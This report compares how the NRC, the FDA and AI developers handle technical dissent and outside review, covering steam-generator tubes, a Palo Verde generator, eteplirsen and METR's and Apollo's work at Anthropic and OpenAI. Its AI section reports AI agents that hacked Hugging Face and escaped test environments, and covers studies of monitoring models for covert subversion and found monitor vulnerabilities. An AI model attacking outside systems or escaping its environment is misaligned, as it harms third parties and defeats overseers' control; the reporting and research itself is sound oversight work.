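Iodine escapes from damaged fuel faster than usual when a reactor shuts down or loses pressure. NRC staff assumed that the rate would rise 500-fold, however much iodine the water contained beforehand. The panel found that in part of the data, the multiplier S was higher when the initial concentration C was lower. With C in microcuries per gram, its fitted line was

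log₁₀ S = 1.906 − 0.355 log₁₀ C.

Cutting C to a tenth therefore raises S by a factor of 10^0.355, or about 2.3. Some plants had accepted a lower limit on iodine in exchange for permission to assume a larger leak in an accident. If a plant cut its iodine limit to a tenth and allowed ten times the leakage, the staff's method would predict the same release as before, while the panel's line would predict about 2.3 times as much.

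However, 500 was a high starting point. The panel's upper estimate of the multiplier was 135 at the usual limit of 1 microcurie per gram, 281 at a tenth of that limit, and 628 at a hundredth. The panel also warned against relying on its line for very low concentrations. So Hopenfeld was right that the staff's reasoning was poor, but their number may still have been safe for most plants. The ACRS again asked for a better method in 2004, but did not object when the NRC dropped the issue in 2006.

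### What the NRC did with the advice

Travers closed the DPO in March 2001 and had the staff draw up an action plan based on the panel's recommendations. The main study, *Resolution of Generic Safety Issue 188* (Reichelt, 2009), covered the effect of shock on cracked tubes. Other researchers tested the jets. Under severe accident conditions, a jet would need more than 10 hours to break through the next tube, and another part of the reactor would probably fail within one hour.

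The ACRS reviewed the staff's work and disagreed with parts of it. The committee still believed that the staff should not use their formula relating voltage to leakage in the wider tubes, and it wanted to keep the question of crack growth open until researchers had made progress on a better model. The staff kept the formula and closed the crack growth question. In May 2009 the committee nevertheless agreed that the NRC could close the whole issue.

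The 2009 report seems to have omitted one of the panel's recommendations. The panel wrote that the staff needed to understand how movement of the plates that hold the tubes could unplug cracks blocked by corrosion, but the report says that the panel recommended no further study of unplugging. This may not matter much, since the panel had accepted the staff's main argument on the subject, and researchers had tested leakage without the plates in place. But anyone checking the plan against the 2009 report alone would not know about the recommendation.

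The staff concluded in 2009 that Hopenfeld's concerns were "not substantiated", but acknowledged in the same report that the older inspection rules had not necessarily ensured that tubes would stay sound. By September 2007 new rules required every American plant of this type to show that its tubes met strength and leakage standards. These rules addressed his central worry, but the staff say they did not write them for that purpose, and the industry had been working on a similar approach since the 1990s. His dissent may have added to the pressure for change, but it is hard to say how much.

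A tube rupture at Indian Point in New York in February 2000 had shown that inspectors could miss a dangerous crack, but it did not test the voltage rule, because the crack was in a bend that the rule did not cover. No operating reactor had suffered a main steam line break by the time of the panel's report, so the evidence against his worst fear comes from calculations and experiments. On severe accidents, Azarm and Sancaktar (2018) still wrote in *Tools and Methods for Assessing the Risk Associated with Consequential Steam Generator Tube Rupture* that tube ruptures could contribute significantly to a plant's risk.

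### One generator at Palo Verde

On 15 December 2016, workers at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona were testing one of Unit 3's two emergency diesel generators when it blew apart. These generators power the safety equipment if both the plant's own supply and the outside grid fail. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one of them out of service. The NRC extended this to 21 days on 23 December, and later to 62. The Arizona Republic reported that the reactor ran for 57 days without its second generator (excerpted in Society of Environmental Journalists, 2017).

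Whether this was safe depended partly on why the generator had failed. If the cause was a design fault, the other generator might have it too. The formula for two reviewers who miss the same flaw also works for two generators that fail together. Suppose that each fails to start with probability q = 0.02 and that their failures have a correlation of r = 0.05. The chance that both fail is then

0.02² + 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0014.

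Once one generator has failed, the chance that the other fails is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 7%. If engineers can show that the causes are unrelated, it falls back to 2%. These figures are invented, but they show why the investigation mattered. Even with unrelated causes, the plant would be about 14 times as likely to have no working generator when it needed one as it was before the first failure.

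Pruett oversaw the NRC's inspectors at plants across its western region, including Palo Verde, and had worked for the agency for nearly 25 years. He filed DPOs against both extensions, arguing that they departed from the NRC's regulations, procedures and usual practice.

According to *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), the panel had four members, one from Pruett's list and three chosen by NRC managers. It reported on 5 June 2017, with a majority, but not all members, finding the extensions justified. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation decided the case on 28 June, about six months after the first extension and long after the reactor had finished running with one generator.

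The panel also made 18 observations, many of which supported Pruett:

- The first extension did not require the plant to shut down if the surviving generator might share the fault, and staff could not adequately explain why. The second did require it.
- NRC guidance told staff not to consider extensions beyond 14 days.
- Staff did not independently check the owner's risk calculation for the first extension.
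- The NRC had refused a similar 65-day request from the Cook plant in 2015, and the panel found no discernible difference between the two requests.

The owner also assumed in its calculation that no other safety equipment would be out of service for testing or maintenance, although the NRC's conditions allowed some of this work. The assumption made the risk look smaller than it was. Lochbaum takes it to mean that everything else would work perfectly, which probably goes too far, because such models normally still allow for equipment breaking down.

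Lochbaum did not understand how the panel could find so many reasons to agree with Pruett and still reject his conclusion. The majority may have distinguished between a badly justified decision and a wrong one, since staff can skip a step in their own guidance and still approve something safe. NRC officials told the Arizona Republic that they had carefully reviewed the risks.

This defence works for missing paperwork but less well for an unchecked risk calculation, because someone has to redo the calculation before anyone can say the result was safe anyway. The panel thought the calculation had needed closer scrutiny. Its most useful advice was probably for the future, including clearer guidance on long outages and a review of unusual approvals before staff treat them as precedents.

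The reactor ran for 57 days without a second generator and had no serious accident, but this does little to settle the argument. The same outcome would have been very likely even if running it that way had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. Outsiders could contribute little while the panel was working. The NRC refused a request for the dissent papers until its review was over, and people learned of the dispute from leaked copies, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Leaks* describes.

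### A drug for 12 boys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal disease that mainly affects boys. Their muscles waste away because they make almost none of the protein dystrophin. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to help patients with certain mutations make a shortened form of the protein.

The FDA can give a drug accelerated approval if the drug changes a measurable marker in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The dispute was over whether eteplirsen raised dystrophin enough to meet that standard. The main trial had only 12 boys. In a later study, according to the drug's US label, average dystrophin in 12 patients rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level after 48 weeks. The median rise was only 0.1 percentage points, so a few patients accounted for much of the average increase.

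Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, thought dystrophin would have to reach about 10% of normal to affect the disease, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. His superior, Janet Woodcock, director of the FDA's drug centre, rejected any such minimum. She said the measurements clearly showed that the drug increased dystrophin in some patients, and she decided to approve it.

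Unger had a lot of support. An outside advisory committee had voted against the drug in April 2016. By his account, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the neurologists, statisticians and pharmacologists on the review all thought the company had not shown that the dose worked. But the disease was fatal, and the FDA had created accelerated approval so that patients with serious illnesses would not have to wait for complete evidence. Reasonable people who agreed on every measurement could still weigh these considerations differently.

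### How the FDA handled the appeal

Unger filed a 27-page appeal with the FDA's Office of Scientific Integrity on 18 July (*Agency Scientific Dispute*, 2016). The Office of the Chief Scientist then convened a standing board, chaired by Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist. The FDA's procedure limits the board to reviewing how the drug centre reached its decision, including whether the centre fully considered the relevant evidence. The board advises the Commissioner, who makes the final decision.

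Unger also complained about Woodcock's role. Pink Sheet's *Eteplirsen Review Timeline* counts eight briefings for her before the company applied for approval and seven afterwards. According to BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, senior staff thought her early involvement had discouraged scientific debate. Although a director is entitled to follow an important case, reviewers who already know what she thinks may find it harder to disagree, and she would also decide whether to overrule them.

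The Commissioner, Robert Califf, circulated a draft decision in Woodcock's favour. Borio objected that it played down the "miniscule" amount of dystrophin, Pink Sheet reports, and Unger disputed the statement in the draft that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence. Califf issued his final decision on 16 September, 60 days after the appeal. He deferred to Woodcock, saying that he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved and that the record adequately supported her.

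The appeal ended without an independent ruling on the science. The board's job was to review the process, and the Commissioner relied on the judgement of the official whose decision he was reviewing. The advisory committee had considered the evidence earlier but had no part in the appeal. The FDA could fix this by having a few outside specialists answer the disputed technical question in writing before the Commissioner decides. He could still approve the drug if he thought patients should be allowed to take the risk.

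The FDA required Sarepta to run another trial to confirm that the drug helped. In April, RAPS (2016) had questioned whether the company would ever run a randomised trial comparing the drug with a placebo once it had approval. The doubt was reasonable, because parents have less reason to accept a placebo when they can get the drug. In 2019, when the FDA was considering golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug, a senior official criticised the company for failing to carry out eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time. The delay left patients taking eteplirsen for years without the evidence the approval was supposed to produce, though it does not show that the drug fails to work.

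Califf had also argued that the approval would not set a precedent. Yet according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs With Exondys*, Sarepta won approval for golodirsen on the same unproven measure after appealing an initial refusal. Unger objected again, this time also raising concerns about infections and kidney damage.

### Did the outside panel change more?

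| | Steam generator tubes | Palo Verde | Eteplirsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the dispute | Four ACRS members and a professor | Four panel members, one from the dissenter's list | A standing FDA board that examined only the process |
| Who decided | Executive director for operations | Director of the reactor office | Commissioner |
| Time to decision | More than nine years from first filing | About six months from the first extension | 60 days from appeal |
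| Result | The rule stood, and years of research followed | The extensions stood, and the panel suggested clearer guidance | The approval stood |
| Later evidence | Mostly favoured the staff, with severe accidents unresolved in 2009 | An uneventful 57 days, which proves little | Confirmatory trial overdue in 2019 |

None of the dissenters overturned the decision he challenged. The ACRS panel seems to have had the most effect, because its report led to a research plan and the committee kept checking the work for eight years. Its members knew the subject well enough to judge the technical arguments, and they belonged to a body that would still exist when the staff reported back.

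Independence may not explain the difference, though. Hopenfeld was challenging a rule that would affect many plants for years, so research could still be useful. Pruett was challenging a temporary permission that had expired before his panel reported. The FDA's board could not have done what the ACRS did, however independent its members were, because its remit excluded the scientific question. Management chose most of the Palo Verde panel, which still produced a long list of criticisms.

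Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. If independence made no difference and one of the three disputes led to substantial follow-up for some other reason, there would be a one in three chance that it was the one with the outside panel. These disputes are also unusually well documented, partly because they were bitter or important, so they may not resemble the ones that agencies settle quietly.

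If outside panels led to changes half the time and internal panels a fifth of the time, researchers would need about 40 cases of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At three DPOs a year, collecting these cases would take the NRC more than 25 years. A quicker test would be to give outside specialists a random sample of closed files, with the conclusions removed, and see how often they reached different ones.

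## Outside review and staff complaint channels at AI developers

AI developers have let outsiders test their models since at least 2023, but few of those outsiders worked inside the companies before 2026. That changed partly because of an accident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI then let researchers from two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), examine its records of the attack. METR studies how people might lose control of AI systems.

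The investigation was small. According to Mother Jones, three researchers had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI developers host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access to internal systems and staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same day to follow. The two companies then agreed quite different terms with their evaluators.

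### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

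Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest.

| Tier | What evaluators see | Who controls publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, apart from redactions | None |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | The evaluator, apart from redactions | METR |

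METR can publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This rule would have helped readers of the Byron report, who could not see what the inspector general's office had left out.

These terms followed difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

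Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for regulators that can penalise the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

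Krell is right that six people cannot read everything, but they don't need to. METR could learn a good deal about Anthropic's safety decisions by reviewing 60 chosen at random, just as one can with a regulator's approvals. Anthropic would have to give METR a full list of decisions to sample from.

### A risk report that failed its review

Anthropic publishes risk reports, similar to safety cases, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. One section covers automated research and development, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. If each model speeds up work on the next, people have less and less time to check that the new one is safe.

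In its 8 May review of this section of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

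METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This matters more than the survey's faults, because a better survey could fix those. A company that looks only for full automation may see no cause for alarm when AI is helping its researchers work twice as fast.

Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic and tried to mark where it affected the review. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

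A reviewer can also reject an argument but accept its conclusion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from the newsletter thezvi, summarises a later METR review as questioning a risk report's method while affirming that the risk was low.

### Twice as fast

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, led to a more important disagreement. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic said in the August report that its models had not reached the threshold.

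Anthropic let METR examine the claim in a project separate from the embedded evaluators' work. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself.

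If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, then AI alone would have raised the rate to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old one, which is just short of two years' progress in one. The same sum gives 1.24 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top, and the 80% is itself very uncertain. So Anthropic may still be some way from the threshold or may already have passed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it has, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's statement could still have been true in August, since METR's estimate describes October.

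The access clearly improved the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models the company had not yet released. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers, which would have made the result more alarming, as very weak evidence.

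In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that readers must therefore trust its judgement more than they should have to. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

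Anthropic's safety argument for secrecy is stronger than the nuclear industry's usually is. Learning why a valve failed at one nuclear plant makes other plants safer, whereas an AI developer that learns why a competitor is progressing so quickly may copy its methods. But Anthropic would have the same commercial reasons for secrecy even if there were no danger, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety argument affected what it removed.

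McCandlish answered METR within a day and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. He did so voluntarily, since none of the reported terms requires Anthropic to accept or reject a finding in writing. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep it to its public mission, could also have asked for an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when thezvi discussed the matter in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

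### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, and thezvi quotes the terms of those agreements at length. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
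| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; it cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
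| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Because Apollo will test the claims separately, readers should be able to see which part of OpenAI's argument is weak even if Apollo can't give an overall verdict.

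OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under a stricter rule for conversations, Apollo cannot publish something it learned by talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team dropped a safety test after a model kept failing it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as records of the dropped test. This rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI a say in whether some of the most useful evidence is published. Apollo can, however, tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

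OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Employees therefore cannot use this channel to report something in confidence. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

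An invented example shows why it matters how interviewees are chosen. Suppose that ten people in a department of 200 know about a fault, and the company approves 20 of the 200 for interviews. If it chose them at random, the assessors would have about a two in three chance of meeting at least one of the ten. A company that knew who the ten were could include or exclude them as it chose, and the assessors wouldn't be able to tell.

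The assessors also have no access to OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outside researchers are missing.

OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It describes its current arrangements as a balance between access and security. In an earlier account of its external testing, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors give it extra protection against confirming its own beliefs. That is a good reason to use outside assessors, and an equally good reason to involve them in deciding what to examine.

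Nathan Calvin, a critic of the programme's scope, called the four projects reasonable collaborations if they are a first step. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something narrower. None of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, so the programme includes technical review but no process audit.

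Narrow projects can still find serious faults. METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In March, a METR employee had found several in Anthropic's systems, also in three weeks. But these were well-defined engineering problems. Someone with three weeks and no access to Slack would find it much harder to learn whether managers ignore warnings.

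### Who chooses the assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who reviews them. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. Judged by the earlier checklist, the clearest weaknesses of these arrangements are the companies' control over who reviews them and the lack of any statute to stop a company from ending the arrangements.

Money is a smaller problem for METR. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR relies on donations, and in August it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. A developer therefore can't cut off METR's funding, but it can deny METR the access it needs to study unreleased models.

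Goodfire has a more obvious conflict of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may still assess OpenAI honestly, and turning down that much money suggests some independence. But its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so it looks more like a specialist contractor than a review body.

Shared assumptions are harder to see. AI safety research is a small field, and people move between developers and the groups that assess them. Reviewers who have written papers with the staff they review will probably overlook some of the same things as those staff, which raises the correlation r between their mistakes. METR has at least been willing to contradict a company that invited it in. It rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, and in November published an estimate that cast doubt on another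 of the company's claims.

### Google, Meta and xAI

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Google and Meta took part. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved what it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to examine companies rather than single models, and to be repeated at intervals rather than with each release.

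That design has an advantage over testing before a release, because a model can do damage inside a company before the public uses it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But the participants had more control over publication than Anthropic now has over METR's reports. xAI is known to have contributed even less, only access and free use of its models. Both arrangements fall well short of placing outsiders among the staff, and it is unclear whether any of the three companies has agreed to do that.

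### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute about dissent drew attention away from OpenAI's plans for outside review. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* in the Hindustan Times gives the fullest account.

Many AI models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Safety researchers read this text, called a chain of thought, to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In the summer of 2026, people at several developers were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning.

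Balesni pursued this technical dissent through whatever contacts he had. He shared the proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. None of the published accounts mentions a formal procedure at OpenAI, like the NRC's, for resolving such a dispute.

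On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to investigate the leak. Its security staff asked Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

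The three describe being given different reasons:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that talking to METR was his job.
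- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as a suggestion that he had leaked its intellectual property, and denies having done so.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, she says, and opened one sensitive message by mistake, which she reported at once.

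Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning. On 8 October the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion with them.

OpenAI's research leaders responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and they agreed with the letter that models need to be kept monitorable. OpenAI later said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it did not object to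 Wang's access to the email account in itself. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person. He may be right, but a single leak investigation could also uncover different misconduct by different people. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and disappearing messages make it hard to prove what anyone shared, though Korbak calls such messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders cannot test its account. An independent investigation with access to the file might settle much of this fairly quickly, but nobody has announced one.

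The case may affect colleagues whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff about this. But the NRC's surveys suggest that staff can fear dissenting without knowing how often managers punish it. Korbak also asked for clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. The rules that came with the November agreements are fairly clear but mostly restrict such contact.

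### Where an employee can take a concern

In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. It offers several internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, let staff anonymously tell a designated officer that the company might be breaking the policy, and promised a way to escalate those reports to the board.

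Anthropic's channel suits complaints better than dissent, because an engineer who thinks a required test is bad has no breach to report. Outsiders also cannot see what happens to warnings that do get through. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had raised worries with executives about security and monitoring before some of the company's agents escaped their test environments. People outside the company cannot easily find out who considered those warnings or why they did not prevent the escapes.

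In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators legal safe harbours. California turned part of this into law that September by passing SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company is breaking the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must give whoever files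 a report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done, and must normally show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter.

The monthly update improves on a hotline that gives employees no follow-up, but it is weaker than a duty to respond, because the company can report progress without accepting or rejecting the concern. The act also forbids retaliation against these employees when they report such dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a danger would have to look for protection elsewhere, even though embedded evaluation depends on such conversations. The attorney general's first annual summary of reports is not due until 2027, so there is no public record yet of how people use the law.

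In Europe an employee can go straight to the regulator. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People who work with a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and can answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Such follow-up is difficult with anonymous letters and with NASA's safety reporting system. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the act. The tool is for reporting broken rules, so a technical objection would have to involve a suspected breach of the act.

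### What public authorities can demand

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, which resembles the reactor committee more closely than any other body in AI. Its members may not have ties to AI developers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with their reasons. They can also send one if they think a model belongs in the stricter category for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to reduce the risk.

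The Commission may do these things, but an alert does not oblige it to. The panel is also at a disadvantage compared with the ACRS, because its members need grounds for suspicion before they can raise an alert. They can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the panel's effectiveness will probably depend heavily on how readily the Commission agrees.

In 2025, lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering annual outside audits of AI developers, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal requirement would prevent a developer from ending the audits because it disliked a finding. It would not by itself make the auditors independent, especially if the developer can choose them.

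The federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI said its four assessors supported its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The accord is loosely worded and easier to satisfy than that pledge, so companies may come to treat it as the standard.

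Courts may examine some of these questions first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth before safety. A court can compel OpenAI to produce documents, which none of its assessors can do.

### A federal bill that could remove the state duties

A federal bill could prevent Illinois's audits from ever beginning. Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft of the bill, which leaked in autumn 2026. According to Wiblin, it would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. It would therefore undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

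In exchange, the draft offered a narrow federal power to stop dangerous training. Only the commerce secretary could seek an order, and only from a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin thinks even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year might not qualify.

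A developer has reasons to want something like this. One national rule is simpler than 50 state ones, and Wiblin himself accepts that Anthropic has cause to fear giving officials wide discretion after its fights with the Trump administration. The draft's critics also liked some of its provisions. Amodei replied to them at length, citing Anthropic's support for SB 53 among other things, and conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law. According to Wiblin, the change would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown systems, but Anthropic had not offered to let them halt training.

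The proposed change would leave states with some influence over who evaluates developers, which matters because developers now choose their own reviewers. But standards for evaluators achieve little if developers don't have to hire any, so the final wording on mandatory evaluations would matter more. The state laws remain in force until Congress passes legislation.

### What each arrangement supplies

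None of these arrangements gives a technical dissenter an equivalent of the NRC's DPO procedure.

| Arrangement | Technical review | Process audit | Complaints | Dissent | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Possible, since METR can assess the company's practices | Staff can share concerns informally | No procedure | None reported |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Yes, on agreed subjects | No | No; contact with unapproved staff must involve OpenAI | No procedure | None reported |
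| METR's pilot with Google and Meta | Yes | Partly; it covered internal use and monitoring | No | No | None reported |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies | No | No | Yes | No panel | No public reply |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes, for certain staff | Only if the employee sees a catastrophic danger or a breach | Monthly updates to the person who reported |
| EU whistleblower tool | No | No | Yes, about breaches of the AI Act | No | Follow-up with the person who reported |
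| EU scientific panel | Yes, through alerts | No | No | No | The Commission may act but need not |
| Illinois law | No | Audits from 2028 | No | No | Depends on the audit rules |
| White House accord | Promised | An outside auditor, promised | No | No | None enforceable |

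## How a review body could work alongside a developer's internal safety evaluation

Anthropic's and OpenAI's reported arrangements lack a duty to respond and a panel for technical dissent. Several researchers have published designs for these parts, but they designed them for different settings, and nobody has tried the parts together.

### Who hears a dissent

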